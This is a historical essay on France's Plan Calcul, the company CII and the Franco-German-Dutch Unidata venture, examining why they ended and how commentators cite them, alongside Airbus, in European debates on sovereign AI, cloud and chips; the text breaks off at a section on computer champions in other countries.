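# Plan Calcul and Unidata as precedents in European debates on sovereign AI and technology

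## What Plan Calcul and Unidata were, and why they ended

Plan Calcul was a French state programme to build a computer industry that did not depend on the United States. President Charles de Gaulle approved it in July 1966. It worked mainly through one company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), which the government formed from two smaller firms and supported with subsidies, loans and public orders. In 1973 CII joined the German company Siemens and the Dutch company Philips in Unidata, a joint venture to sell a full range of European computers against IBM, the American market leader. Two years later the French government chose instead to merge CII with the American-owned computer maker Honeywell-Bull, and Unidata broke up. European writers and officials still cite the episode in arguments about whether Europe should pay for its own AI companies, cloud services and chips.

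### Why France wanted its own computers

In the early 1960s France had one large computer maker, the Compagnie des Machines Bull, and it was running out of money. Bull had built its business on punched-card machines. Mounier-Kuhn (1995), in *Un exportateur dynamique mais vulnérable*, describes how the company invested unwisely in conventional card equipment during the 1950s and then, in 1960, faced competition from a wave of small business computers. Bull also leased its machines, so it had to pay to build each one long before the rent came in, which it could no longer afford. General Electric rescued the company in 1964 by buying half of it.

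The French authorities approved that deal in May 1964, according to Bull's own company history. Sandholtz (1992) recounts in *High-Tech Europe* that de Gaulle still took it badly. French worries grew when the new management dropped two Bull computers from the product line, which put jobs and research capacity at risk.

IBM was the larger problem. By one estimate for 1966, IBM-France held 70% of the French market and Bull-General Electric 15%. IBM's machines were bigger and more expensive, so its share was higher by value than by number. OECD figures for 1967 give IBM 43% of the computers installed in France and 63% of their value, and Bull-General Electric 31% of the computers and 20% of the value.

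France and the United States then quarrelled over nuclear weapons. France was building a nuclear force outside NATO's control, and its atomic energy commission wanted the most powerful American computers for the work. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (April 1964) had stated that the United States opposed new national nuclear forces unless they formed part of a NATO force. Washington accordingly refused export licences for large IBM and Control Data machines. Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), a set of historical slides from the French computing research institute, dates the refusal to May 1965. Most other accounts give 1966, and the American press reported it in May of that year. The refusal probably came first and the public row a year later, which would make 1966 the right date for its political effect.

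The embargo was narrower than accounts often suggest. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, second only to the United States, and Control Data alone had 32 machines there. Washington withheld help with weapons design, and this remained a difficult issue for years. When Control Data asked in the mid-1970s to export its 7600 model to the French commission's military division, Secretary of State Kissinger sent the request to President Ford (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*). A related document in U.S. State Department records shows that IBM protested because officials had consistently told it such sales were off limits, and now a competitor seemed about to make one.

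The grievance that did most to start Plan Calcul concerned very large scientific computers, but the plan's objective, according to Inria's slides, was a mid-range line of computers for business use. The slides describe the large machine, known as P4, as "very vague".

### How the plan worked

A report under the name of François-Xavier Ortoli, a senior official, set out the scheme on 13 July 1966, and a restricted council of ministers took its decisions on 19 July. The government created an agency, the Délégation à l'informatique, whose head (the *délégué*) answered directly to the prime minister. The first head, Robert Galley, came from the atomic energy commission. Maurice Allègre, a mining engineer who had worked in the finance minister's private office, ran the agency from 1968 to 1974 with a staff of about forty.

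The agency's main instrument was CII, a company formed by the merger of the Compagnie européenne d'Automatisme Électronique (CAE) and the Société d'Électronique et d'Automatisme (SEA). CII dates from December 1966, though Sandholtz puts the merger in 1967, the year funding began. Its main shareholders were two big rival electrical groups, Thomson and the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité (CGE).

State subsidies for the first phase, 1967 to 1971, came to 460 million francs, within a programme of over one billion. The government also provided loans and told public bodies to prefer CII when they bought computers. Sandholtz gives slightly different figures, with 450 million francs (about $90 million at the time) planned for 1967–70, about 640 million spent, and a second plan of 1,030 million for 1971–75.

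Even technical independence came slowly. CII's first machines were American designs, built under licence from Scientific Data Systems, a Californian company. It then developed its own computers, including the Iris 50 and Iris 80 mainframes (large central computers that serve a whole organisation) and the Mitra 15 minicomputer. About a fifth of the first plan's money went to electronic components, most of it to Sescosem, a chip maker inside the Thomson group. CII still bought its chips from American suppliers, against the terms of the plan, because a computer with second-rate chips would have been even harder to sell. The plan also had a smaller champion, Sperac, for peripherals such as printers, disk drives and card readers. Sperac did not last long, Mounier-Kuhn notes in *Les périphériques, un objet central*, but tenders and the variety of possible suppliers kept competition alive in that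 part of the industry.

### From a business plan to an arsenal

*Plan Calcul* (2022), an article in the *Business History Review*, is the most thorough archival criticism of the plan's design. It argues that the government set out to avoid an "arsenal" and ended up building one. The term comes from Jean-Jacques Salomon, a French scholar of science policy, who used it for industries in which the state is banker, entrepreneur, supervisor and customer at once. Weapons programmes can do well under this arrangement because the state is the only buyer anyway, whereas a computer company has to win customers from IBM.

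The officials of 1965 and 1966 wanted an industrial operation with private customers. Business machines, which handled tasks such as payrolls and invoices, made up 70% of the computers installed in 1964, and a French maker would have to sell in that market if it hoped to eventually survive without subsidy.

They then gave the job to CAE and SEA, which hardly knew that market. The two firms had their experience in military work, scientific computing and industrial control. Both copies of SEA's Dorothée computer, for instance, went to weapons establishments, one to the naval works at Ruelle and the other to a ballistics laboratory. One of the industrial bids for the plan, from June 1966, was already presented as an answer to "civil and military needs" together. Bull knew the market well, but General Electric now owned half of it, and a plan for independence from the United States could not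 easily rely on an American affiliate. Officials had to defend the choice even inside the administration, where an undated note, now in the archives, was titled with the question of why Bull-General Electric did not get the leading role.

With IBM and Bull already in most offices, CII turned to customers the government could bring it. The correspondence behind *Plan Calcul* includes files from the spring and summer of 1968 on which computer the Ministry of Equipment should choose and which ones air traffic control should use. In them, the Délégation writes to the ministries about individual purchases. The correspondence also includes a March 1968 request for extra funding for a "military Plan Calcul" and a January 1969 revision of CII's agreement with the state. By then the state was supplying the money, making decisions that a company's owners would normally make, and placing many of the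 orders.

This account convincingly explains how CII got its customers, but it doesn't fully explain why CII never caught up, because American electronics firms had also depended on government contracts. OECD experts who studied the question in the late 1960s thought American space and defence programmes had probably sped up the early stages of new components, but they gave more weight to American makers' large and demanding home market. On that view, selling to ministries hurt CII less than the lack of private buyers who would have forced it to build what offices wanted. Leaving out Bull, whatever the political case for it, made those buyers much harder to reach.

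### Unidata

The French market alone was too small for this. The journalist and publisher Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber wrote in his 1967 bestseller *Le défi américain* that Europe had to choose between a Plan Calcul for the whole continent and domination by IBM. Allègre maintains that the planners had expected from the start to need European partners.

Siemens relied on the American company RCA for its mainframe technology until RCA left the computer business in 1971. CII offered to take RCA's place. The two companies were close to an agreement in early 1972 when Philips asked to join, and in July 1973 the three announced that they would develop and market computers together under the Unidata name. *The European Enterprise as a “Fortress”* (Hilger, 2008) stresses that the French and German governments both pushed for the venture, and interprets it as a defensive move against American competitors.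 The partners started from a weak position, with about 9% of the European market between them.

Unidata planned to copy IBM's successful approach of offering a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same software. A customer who outgrew a small computer could move to a larger one without rewriting its programs, and so had little reason to consider another maker. According to Sandholtz, Philips was to supply the two smallest models, Siemens and CII were to share the middle of the range, and CII was to build the two largest. Léon Surleau, who was responsible for software support at CII, recalls that Unidata's machines were compatible with IBM's, which would have let IBM's customers switch.

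Every machine in a family of this kind had to execute the same instructions in the same way, so part of the work was checking that they did. The Belgian engineer de Wasseige (2026) ran the department that tested the smallest model. His team verified the basic instructions one by one, such as addition, subtraction and reading from memory, and then the instructions that controlled card equipment, disks and magnetic tapes.

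The first Unidata computers shipped in 1974. By 1975 Siemens and Philips were building and selling theirs, while CII was behind on both development and production. The partners had no common management. Intercompany committees ran the venture slowly and with poor coordination, until the three companies agreed that they needed a joint headquarters in Brussels. CII asked the French government to support the new structure, which brought the question of CII's future to ministers who were already arguing about it.

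They had two main options. CII could stay in Unidata and perhaps buy Honeywell-Bull later, or it could merge with Honeywell-Bull immediately, which would bring Bull back under French majority ownership. Honeywell, another American company, had by then taken over General Electric's computer business, including its share of Bull. During 1973 and 1974 the government leaned towards Unidata. After President Georges Pompidou died in April 1974 and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing won the election, the supporters of the merger prevailed. The new government abolished the post of *délégué* in September 1974 and announced the merger in May 1975.

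Siemens and Philips said the merged company could not stay in Unidata because it would bring Honeywell into a venture meant to resist American firms. The Dutch government wanted the two remaining partners to carry on, but the West German government was unenthusiastic. Philips withdrew, and Unidata formally ended in December 1975. CII became part of the merged company, CII-Honeywell-Bull, in 1976. Writers date the end of the whole affair differently mostly because they are referring to different events: the closing of the agency in 1974, the end of Unidata in 1975 or the end of CII in 1976. Sandholtz lists a "third Plan Calcul" for 1976–80, but over nine-tenths of that money went to the merged company, and the policy of 1966 had ended by then.

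### Failure or sabotage

Allègre has never accepted that the plan failed. In an interview with The European Scientist about his memoir, *Souveraineté technologique française*, he says it was "sabotaged" while it was succeeding. According to Allègre, CGE's chairman, Ambroise Roux, wanted to sink CII to weaken Thomson, which supervised it, and then take Thomson over. He says that as soon as Pompidou died, CGE and the Ministry of Industry negotiated secretly with Honeywell, with the Élysée's consent but without the knowledge of Thomson's chairman, CII, the Germans or Allègre himself. The publisher's description of the memoir blames Roux for preparing the sabotage and Giscard for triggering it.

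Allègre is an interested witness, since he ran the agency and lost his post in the reversal, and he gave his account about fifty years later. But people with no reason to help him support much of it. Sandholtz, an outside scholar, also writes that France "torpedoed" Unidata and places the turning point at the change of president. Jacques Stern, who later headed Bull, opposed Unidata, and former CII and Bull engineers discuss his recollections in an exchange of letters (Picard, Surleau and colleagues (2015), in *Echanges suite à l'interview de Jacques Stern*). Stern calls Unidata "un projet dément", a mad scheme by people who knew nothing about running a company. He also says that he intervened against it in a purely personal capacity, and that every important industrial decision went up to the Élysée. That fits Allègre's account of a decision that a few well-placed people made in private.

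The secrecy claim is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. If the government was considering a merger with Honeywell-Bull during 1973, as Sandholtz reports, then the idea was circulating while Pompidou was alive, and Giscard chose an existing option. Both could be true if the principle was debated openly and the terms were negotiated in secret. Accounts of CGE's motives also differ, and some say it acted more from fear that Siemens, its competitor in electrical equipment, would dominate than from a plot against Thomson. The American computer columnist Herb Grosch, writing at the time, listed Siemens's weight in the joint venture, the world slump and the fading of Gaullism among the things that had weakened CII (Grosch, in *Checkup Time III*).

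Allègre's concessions are probably more telling. He says that France started from almost nothing in computing, whereas its aircraft programmes could build on established companies, and that CII would have needed public money for a good while longer before it made a profit. He tried to get smaller firms to make peripherals and small computers around CII but found no serious takers. He also says the agency itself was at fault for not seeing that CGE and Thomson could never get along. That last admission makes the charge of "sabotage" much less convincing. The plan left its one champion owned by two rivals, so if their rivalry broke the company, that was as much a flaw in the plan's design as an attack from outside.

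The two explanations therefore concern somewhat different questions. There is good evidence that a political decision ended Unidata in 1975. Its prospects of otherwise becoming a viable competitor looked poor, since it had a 9% market share, the French partner's machines were late, and it was managed by committee. Still, less than two years passed between the venture's announcement and the merger, which was too short a time to judge its viability from sales.

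Allègre is more convincing when he argues that the state went on to spend more on the merged company than Unidata would have cost. No one can know what Unidata would have cost, but the state did spend heavily on the merged company, so the merger did not get it out of the computer business. CII-Honeywell-Bull received 1,326 million francs from the third plan, further sums to cover CII's past losses, and a guarantee of 4 billion francs in government purchases over 1976–80. The two earlier plans together had cost about 1,670 million francs.

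The engineers still disagree about whether Unidata should have been abandoned. In the 2015 letters, Surleau calls the decision a monumental error, and Michel Elie, who worked on Unidata's networking, thinks the project was on the right track. Jacques Printz, formerly of Bull, dismisses a European Airbus of computing as "une chimère". Philippe Picard notes that nearly all general-purpose computer makers have since vanished, and asks how long Unidata would have lasted even with steady support. Elie also remembers a meeting in the late 1990s at which the people who had made the decisions each defended the position they had held twenty years before. This is a reason to give extra weight to anything a participant says against his own side.

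### What survived

The most durable product of Plan Calcul was IRIA, which the government founded in 1967 to do research in computing and automation. It is now Inria, France's national institute for the field. Printz, who became a professor of software engineering after leaving Bull, complains in the letters that he could discuss his subject only with people at American universities such as MIT and Stanford, and that Inria was no use to him. He calls this a complete betrayal of the goals Inria had at the start of Plan Calcul. The plan also paid for a large expansion of computer science teaching.

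CII's successful machine was a small computer, the Mitra 15, introduced in 1971. Production reached 7,929, a long run for a company whose main purpose was to build mainframes. Siemens kept developing its share of the Unidata range after the break-up and sold the descendants as its 7.000 series. Elie writes that CII's engineers designed a network architecture for Unidata in step with Cyclades, a French research network whose researchers were in close contact with the American builders of the early internet, and that parts of this work went into the merged company's communications products. Elie adds that the merger broke up the teams that had designed CII's central processors, and that many of the most creative people left. The Bull name survives and now belongs to a French maker of supercomputers.

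Allègre says that the Germans held the break-up against France for years. When the European Commission and a dozen electronics companies met in the early 1980s to plan ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology, Unidata came up repeatedly.

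## What commentators say the precedent teaches

In today's arguments about AI and cloud services, by contrast, explicit references to Unidata or Plan Calcul seem rare. Among the writers who make them, Allègre himself and Giles Merritt, founder of the think tank Friends of Europe, apply the episode to AI. Tariq Krim, a French internet entrepreneur, applies it to cloud services and networks, and an unnamed blogger writing on the history of digital sovereignty applies it to Gaia-X, the Franco-German project for common cloud rules. Two of these four texts are in French and two in English, and none is by a serving official. Merritt also discusses Europe's chip makers, but none of the four writers discusses the EU's Chips Act or EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership.

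Some commentators choose other precedents. After ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, led a €1.7 billion funding round for the French AI company Mistral, an analyst in RCR Wireless News' *Europe’s calculated step toward AI sovereignty* compared the deal with Airbus and Concorde. A German paper on digital sovereignty from the Bundesbank (2026) uses aviation in the early 1970s as its model for how European technology companies could grow. President Macron's advisers called their AI effort "Project Marengo", after one of Napoleon's victories, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). Writers who cite only aircraft leave out Unidata, the nearest case in computing, which dates from the same years as the aviation examples and went badly.

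### Whether the state can pick winners

When the French government approved the merger of CII with Honeywell-Bull in 1975, Time reported that France had given up pursuing a "chimera". The magazine also called the merger the second American takeover of a French computer firm in two decades. That was formally wrong, because French shareholders held the majority in the new company. But Allègre, who draws the opposite lesson from the affair, agrees with Time that it was an American takeover. He told The European Scientist that the company's French label was camouflage and that Honeywell controlled it closely.

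The interviewer put a more general criticism of state planning to Allègre. The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished between a state that sets a framework for private plans and one that directs the whole economy under a single plan. Steve Jobs said in 1984 that innovation rarely comes from large companies or the state. Allègre thinks Hayek was basically right, though he notes that Hayek had Soviet planning in mind, and he says he learned from his own bad experience that Jobs was right too. But he replies that successful countries intervene anyway, citing the American defence research agency DARPA, President Biden's Inflation Reduction Act and public money for mRNA vaccines.

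That is a good answer to people who think governments should stay out of technology, but a weaker one to those who think governments are bad at choosing companies. A research agency can fund several teams and drop the ones that fail, whereas the French government put almost all its support for mainframes into one company, CII.

A plan can also fail because its organisers choose too little. Olivier Ezratty, a French technology writer, criticised France's 2017 AI plan for this in Opinions Libres' *Les hauts et les bas du plan France Intelligence Artificielle* (2017). The organisers consulted 559 people and produced 350 pages in two months, but they gave the plan's actions no owner, budget or timetable. Ezratty blames oversized committees that tried to please everyone, and sees the same pattern in French technology plans since the 2000s. The 1966 Plan Calcul does not fit this pattern, because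 it had a head who answered to the prime minister, a budget and a schedule. Its problem was what the government had chosen, and the stronger political leadership that Ezratty asks for would not have fixed that.

### Too little money

Merritt, in *Europe's AI weakness has a long history of missed opportunities*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He describes 75 years in which Europeans invented things and then failed to pay for their development. Britain had the Ferranti Mk1 computer in 1951, but the American Univac soon outsold it with the help of military and space programmes. Siemens was an early developer of the ultrapure silicon used in chips, but by the time it built a modern chip plant in the 1980s, the Japanese dominated the business. Merritt says that military contracts were essential to IBM's growth, while European governments were "too stingy" to support their own companies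 enough.

Plan Calcul is one of his examples, and he gets much of it wrong. He dates it to 1965, a year early, and centres it on Bull, although the plan's champion was CII. He then says that Bull was so short of capital that Giscard eventually agreed to its sale to General Electric, as though the sale came at the end of the plan. The sale came two years before the plan and helped to prompt it, as Bull's published company history confirms. Merritt has probably confused two of Giscard's decisions. Giscard authorised the General Electric deal as finance minister, and about a decade later, as president, he chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull.

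The error does little to weaken Merritt's general point about Europe. Bull did run out of capital, and the true order of events arguably supports him better, since France let an American company take half of its main computer maker and then had to pay for a new one. But a sale in 1964 cannot show that a plan begun in 1966 was underfunded. Merritt would need evidence about CII to show that, and the evidence is mixed. As Allègre says, CII needed more money than it got before it could make a profit. But it also had too few private customers, and more subsidy would not necessarily have brought them in.

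Unidata would have been a better example for Merritt's argument. He complains that national governments were reluctant to join European projects, but he does not mention France's 1975 decision to leave Unidata, which is a very clear case of this.

Merritt's own figures also weaken the case for paying for a champion. According to him, European productivity grew by 2.7% a year between 1975 and 2000, about twice the American rate, and American growth overtook it only when Americans adopted computers faster. Europe's faster growth therefore began just as it lost its joint computer company. Merritt ends by suggesting that who owns AI may matter less than who uses it best. This supports spreading the technology through the economy, which a government could do without owning or sponsoring an AI company.

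### Giving up too soon

Allègre criticises the state more for its lack of persistence than for the size of its budget. He thinks it broke a promise of long-term support just as Unidata was starting to work, and he wants Europe to behave differently over AI. He gave the interview shortly after Macron presented an ecological plan, which dates it to autumn 2023. Asked about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, he said that AI was simply the latest improvement in computing, that its development was inevitable and that Europe had to be present. He thinks Europe has good scientists in the field, but that its industry is late as usual and needs "une politique industrielle musclée" (a forceful industrial policy).

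He says more about the method than about AI. He thinks the state should work with industry to select the sectors that will be critical, then offer companies large resources without telling them what to do, and that it may protect a strategic industry, but only for a while. He admires MITI, the Japanese industry ministry, which by his account picked a sector, selected the best companies and made them work together. The second half of his book on technological sovereignty sets out proposals for digital industries and for electrification.

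His experience with CII does little to support the Japanese part of this. The plan made partners of Thomson and CGE, and he does not explain how officials would know next time which rivals they can safely push together. He also says the Délégation's plan for digital electronic components was a success but had no follow-up because the industry minister took the subject over for his own ministry. Yet CII was still buying American chips, so the components plan cannot have done much for its independence.

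Another of Allègre's rules, that it is better to start from something that exists, is easier to defend. He gave it when asked why France's nuclear programme had succeeded, and pointed to the atomic energy commission that de Gaulle had created soon after the war. By his own account, computing did not meet that condition in 1966. European AI would meet it more easily, though how easily depends on whether good researchers and a few young companies count as an industry.

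### Partners who were also rivals

The blog post *History of digital sovereignty initiatives in Europe* has the longest list of failed ventures. In the early 1960s Siemens, Olivetti and Bull discussed forming a joint company called Eurodata, and the British firm ICT later joined the talks. They gave up because their business plans and company cultures were too different. In 2005 France and Germany started Quaero, a European search engine, but Germany soon left to develop its own technology under the name Theseus. The French government then planned a national cloud company, Andromède. Its backers disagreed about strategy and formed two companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, which each stood to receive more than €100 million. Numergy closed after four years, and Cloudwatt ended its service in 2020. The next entry is Gaia-X, which is based on common standards instead of a jointly owned company.

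The post describes Unidata as perhaps a second attempt at Eurodata and names the partners as Siemens, Philips and Bull. The French partner was CII, and this small error obscures the choice between Unidata and Honeywell-Bull that ended the venture. The post also says Plan Calcul cost $100 million. That is close to what the government planned to spend in the first four years, but the two plans together cost over $300 million at the same exchange rate.

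Once the error about the partner is corrected, Unidata fits the list less well. Eurodata and Andromède broke up because the participants disagreed. Siemens, Philips and CII coordinated their work badly, but they had agreed on the need for a joint headquarters before the French government made its choice. The most damaging rivalry was inside France, between CII's two main owners. A supporter of European joint ventures could reasonably reply that Unidata's history is a reason to have a single management and owners who want the same thing, but is weak evidence about how many countries should take part.

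### A partial success

Krim (2023) comes closest to treating the plan as a success. In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée*, published in an Annales des Mines journal in September 2023, he writes that France became one of the world's digital leaders "dans la foulée du plan Calcul" (in the wake of Plan Calcul). He mentions the early microcomputer that François Gernelle designed around an Intel processor, the Transpac data network, and Minitel, the terminal through which French households used online services before the web. He dates the decline to the arrival of the commercial internet in the 1990s. He argues that part of the French elite wanted to join the open network at once without checking whether French telecoms companies could prosper on it, while the state and large firms handed their software work to consultants.

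The phrase "in its wake" gives the order of events but not the cause. Most of Krim's examples come from telecommunications, and he credits Transpac and Minitel to the research centres CNET and CCETT, not to CII or the Délégation. Transpac also ran on the X.25 standard. According to the blog post on digital sovereignty, the European research network Euronet lost its importance because the internet's protocols were better than X.25 and spread faster. Krim could have made a stronger case from Inria and from Cyclades, the research network led by Louis Pouzin. He credits Pouzin with the datagram, an idea behind the internet's original design, but does not connect this with the plan.

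Krim and Allègre disagree about what happened after 1975. Krim mentions Honeywell as one of several American partners and thinks France still kept its lead in ideas and technology. Allègre thinks the merged company declined for decades. They are partly discussing different industries, since France could lose ground in mainframes while its telephone engineers did very well.

Krim wants infrastructure that does not depend on the large American platforms, rather than another Plan Calcul. He also wants enough spare capacity to keep a minimum service running if a digital conflict like the one in Ukraine reached the rest of Europe. He says the old French strength belonged to a closed technical world, in which manufacturers, standards bodies and telecoms operators set the pace of innovation in advance. European governments and companies have no such control over the pace of AI, so even a generous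 reading of the 1970s offers them only limited guidance.

### Opération Prométhée

The most expensive recent proposal for French AI is Opération Prométhée, which Tristan Claret-Trentelivres, Raphaël Doan, Aymeric Roucher and Victor Storchan published in the review *Le Grand Continent* on 8 July 2026. They want France to have a frontier laboratory, one that builds models as capable as the best in the world, and to compete seriously within three years. They expect this to bring strategic independence and economic benefits. In July they said France would have to raise several hundred billion euros of private capital from French savings and foreign investors. In September, in *Le prix de l’indépendance à l’âge de l’IA* (2026), they put the cost at 620 billion euros over three years and called the financing entirely realistic.

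That is a little over 200 billion euros a year, or around 7% of France's annual output. Macron has persuaded the Japanese investor Softbank to put up to 75 billion euros into French projects, according to Energy Connects, but Prométhée would need more than eight times that amount.

*Le Grand Continent* published the September article with a picture labelled with de Gaulle's name, but the authors' introduction does not mention Plan Calcul. An allusion to de Gaulle is not enough to count as a reference to the plan, since he also backed the French nuclear programme, which makes a more flattering comparison. Doan and Storchan had already answered a common objection to Gaullist projects, that they are pursued for prestige. In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), written with Antoine Levy, they said that Europe should make the effort for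 the sake of "very real power" and not as "a policy of prestige", because language models would be part of almost every kind of business by 2030–35, from document analysis to factory maintenance.

Two replies appeared on 30 July. In Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l’IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026), the economist Julien Pillot doubts the plan because France depends on foreign technology and lacks the funding, and because American giants would capture much of the value. Jérôme Clech, a researcher associated with Sciences Po, is more hopeful in Atlantico's *La France peut encore rattraper son retard en matière d’IA* (2026). He sees a way to catch up through heavy investment in computing and the alliances Mistral is making. The summaries at the top of the two articles do not name Plan Calcul either.

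The September article at least offers an answer to Pillot's point about funding. His point about foreign technology is harder to answer, and Plan Calcul would support it, because CII began by building American computers under licence and kept buying American chips. The plan to use foreign capital could also bring back a problem from 1975, when Siemens and Philips refused to accept a partner with Honeywell among its owners. If foreign investors supply a large share of the 620 billion euros, the proposal will have to specify how much of the laboratory they can own before it stops being independent.

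Governments have since chosen a European version of the idea. On 2 December 2026, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a research laboratory for sovereign AI that will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Its founders are the European Commission and seven countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, the home countries of the three Unidata partners.

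## Airbus and other programmes of the period as comparisons

European politicians who want a joint technology project usually cite Airbus rather than Unidata. French and German companies founded the aircraft consortium in 1970 with money from their governments, and it has since overtaken Boeing.

### "An Airbus of" chips, AI and data

Neelie Kroes, then the EU's digital commissioner, asked "Why not a digital Airbus, or an Airbus for the chip sector?", according to *Europe's Top Digital Commissioner Has Called for an "Airbus for Chips"*. She probably said this in 2012, because she recalled in *Electronics for Europe* (Kroes, 2013) that she had asked the industry to cooperate "just over a year ago". She wanted companies to cooperate across borders, which did not require a new company.

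In summer 2018 Peter Altmaier, the German economy minister, suggested a European AI company modelled on Airbus, the German weekly Jungle World reported. That December, after critics had faulted Germany's own AI strategy for lacking vision and money, he said, "We need a kind of Airbus for AI" (Reuters, *Germany seeks European cooperation on artificial intelligence*, 2018). By August 2019 he and the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, were using the Airbus name for a less ambitious plan, modelled on the Battery Alliance, which supports many companies along a supply chain, according to Agence Europe's *Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire want to create an “Airbus of artificial intelligence”*.

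Chrétien (2018), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, thought Europe needed an AI "giant" less than a strategy covering every field that AI affects, including infrastructure and research. Later proposals still used the Airbus comparison. CEPS's *United Europe of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Airbus and the Ariane rocket as precedents for a joint AI effort. In *Europe needs ‘Airbus for AI’ to ensure digital sovereignty* (2025), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle wants an EU-led initiative run on commercial lines. For cloud services, Margiovanni, in *Airbus and European Sovereign Cloud*, says Gaia-X was supposed to be "the Airbus of data". A supporter of the consortium model for cloud computing, quoted in Briefly's *Europe building an Airbus for the cloud age*, thinks it may need one or two decades.

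The phrase can therefore mean one company, a subsidised network or just closer cooperation. The original Airbus was a much more specific arrangement.

### How governments built Airbus

In 1965 the French, British and West German governments began studying a wide-body airliner together, and two years later they agreed to pay its entire development cost. According to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025), the partners formed the consortium Airbus Industrie in 1970, and Spain and the Netherlands soon joined. The consortium became a single company only in 2001, but it had one management for design, purchasing and marketing from the start.

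No private investors were ready to finance a direct competitor to Boeing, according to American Compass (2023), an American think tank that favours industrial policy. Much of the money for Airbus therefore came as launch aid, a government loan to develop a new aircraft, which the manufacturer repays from sales. If the aircraft sells badly, the government bears much of the loss.

Each country made part of the same aircraft. French firms built the cockpit, the control systems and part of the fuselage, German firms built other fuselage sections, and the British company Hawker Siddeley made the wings. The Dutch made the moving parts of the wings, and Spain made the horizontal tailplane.

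Roger Béteille, who led the programme, spent a lot of time finding out what airlines wanted. When Air France and Lufthansa asked for a smaller aircraft, he cut the planned 300 seats to between 225 and 250. That let Airbus replace a Rolls-Royce engine with a cheaper American one. Britain left the project in response and later returned with a smaller share. American components made up about a third of the aircraft's value, more than any single European country contributed, and Airbus's salespeople emphasised this to American airlines. CII's use of American chips and licences looks less damning in comparison. Airbus kept control of the design and its relations with customers, and bought much of the rest from outside suppliers.

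Sales were still slow. Air France ordered six of the first model, the A300, in 1971, but by the time the aircraft entered service in 1974, the oil shock had made airlines cautious, and few bought it apart from state-owned ones. Eastern Airlines became the first American customer in 1977, after Airbus offered it four aircraft on trial for one dollar. The smaller A320, introduced in 1988, made Airbus profitable, but only in the mid-1990s, nearly thirty years after the governments had agreed to pay.

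### Whether the aid paid off

In 1995 the economists Damien Neven and Paul Seabright simulated the aircraft market and estimated that governments would probably earn a comfortable return on what they had spent to launch Airbus. Ten years later, in *National and European Champions*, Seabright wrote that events seemed to have confirmed this. But most of the benefit came from profits that Boeing would otherwise have made. Consumers gained only modestly, because splitting the market reduced the manufacturers' economies of scale and Airbus's arrival weakened a third competitor, McDonnell Douglas. Seabright concluded that such subsidies might make sense for Europe alone but were self-defeating for the world.

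He also acknowledged that reliable accounts did not exist. His 2005 verdict predates the commercial record of the A380, the double-decker that entered service in 2007. According to Works in Progress, Airbus never came close to recovering the A380's $25 billion development cost.

Airbus also received public support beyond launch aid. American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* lists World Trade Organization findings of over €1 billion in research funding, over €1 billion in infrastructure grants and billions of dollars in share transfers and new equity. The list comes from the US Trade Representative, who argued Boeing's side of the dispute, but any full estimate of the return to taxpayers would have to include these sums. A later study, *Airbus versus Boeing revisited*, analyses the wide-body market empirically, where earlier studies had used simulations,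 but it covers competition and trade disputes and does not estimate that return.

### Airbus and Unidata side by side

Allègre calls Unidata the "embryo" of an Airbus for computing. He told The European Scientist that its founders had the same determination as those of Airbus, and lasting funding from the French and German governments. He concedes that Unidata had a weaker industrial base, but the two ventures also differed in several other ways.

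| | Airbus | Unidata | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial base | Experienced aircraft makers, though with falling sales | Two large electronics groups and CII, which was new to business computing | Documented |
| Customers | A small number of airlines, many of them state-owned | Many offices, most of them private | Documented |
| Product cycle | Decades | About six years between IBM's main ranges | Dates documented, effect inferred |
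| Lock-in to the incumbent | Airlines could add an Airbus to a Boeing fleet | Customers' software ran on IBM machines | Inferred from how customers used the products |
| Partners | Parts of one aircraft, one management | Whole computers, run by committees | Structure documented, effect inferred |
| Political support | From 1967 until well after the first sales | From 1973 to 1975 | Documented |

The division of work probably explains some of the rivalry inside Unidata. A company that makes only wings has little to sell if it leaves an aircraft consortium, but each Unidata partner made complete computers and could leave with a product, as Siemens did with its 7.000 series. Works in Progress attributes Unidata's collapse to weak leadership, duplicated engineering and partners who each pushed their own technology. It does not mention the French government's decision to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull,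 even though it lists consistent political strategy among the conditions for success.

France may have made that decision because it had the merger to fall back on in computing, whereas the failure of Airbus might have brought down its aircraft industry. This explanation is more likely than a general dislike of intervention. Allègre says that under Giscard it became "incongru" (out of place) for the state to intervene, yet France backed Airbus throughout Giscard's presidency. Sales do not explain the difference either. In 1975 the A300 had been in service for a year and had hardly any customers beyond state airlines, so a minister who judged by orders could have given up on both ventures.

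Computers also became outdated faster than aircraft. The A300 was still modern when Eastern tried it three years after its introduction. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964 and their successors in 1970, so a rival computer that went three years without customers would have lost half its useful life on the market.

Seabright thinks aerospace is unusually well suited to public sponsorship. Fixed costs are very high, unit costs fall steeply as production grows, and customers want fairly similar things, so a new manufacturer needs commitment more than flexibility. He says this does not hold for computer hardware and most software. His argument fits the minicomputers and personal computers that came later better than the mainframe business of 1973, which also had high fixed costs and one stable leader.

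Some European aerospace programmes of the period failed commercially. Concorde, which Britain and France began in 1962, cost about ten times as much to develop as the Boeing 727 and had little prospect of covering its costs. The VFW-Fokker 614, a German-Dutch regional jet, struggled to find customers, and the project collapsed when state aid ended in 1977. These programmes had much the same sponsors and industry as Airbus, so Airbus's attention to customers probably made a real difference.

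### Computer champions in other countries

If state-backed computer makers had failed everywhere, the market would be a more likely cause than the plan, but failures mainly in France would suggest that the plan was at fault.

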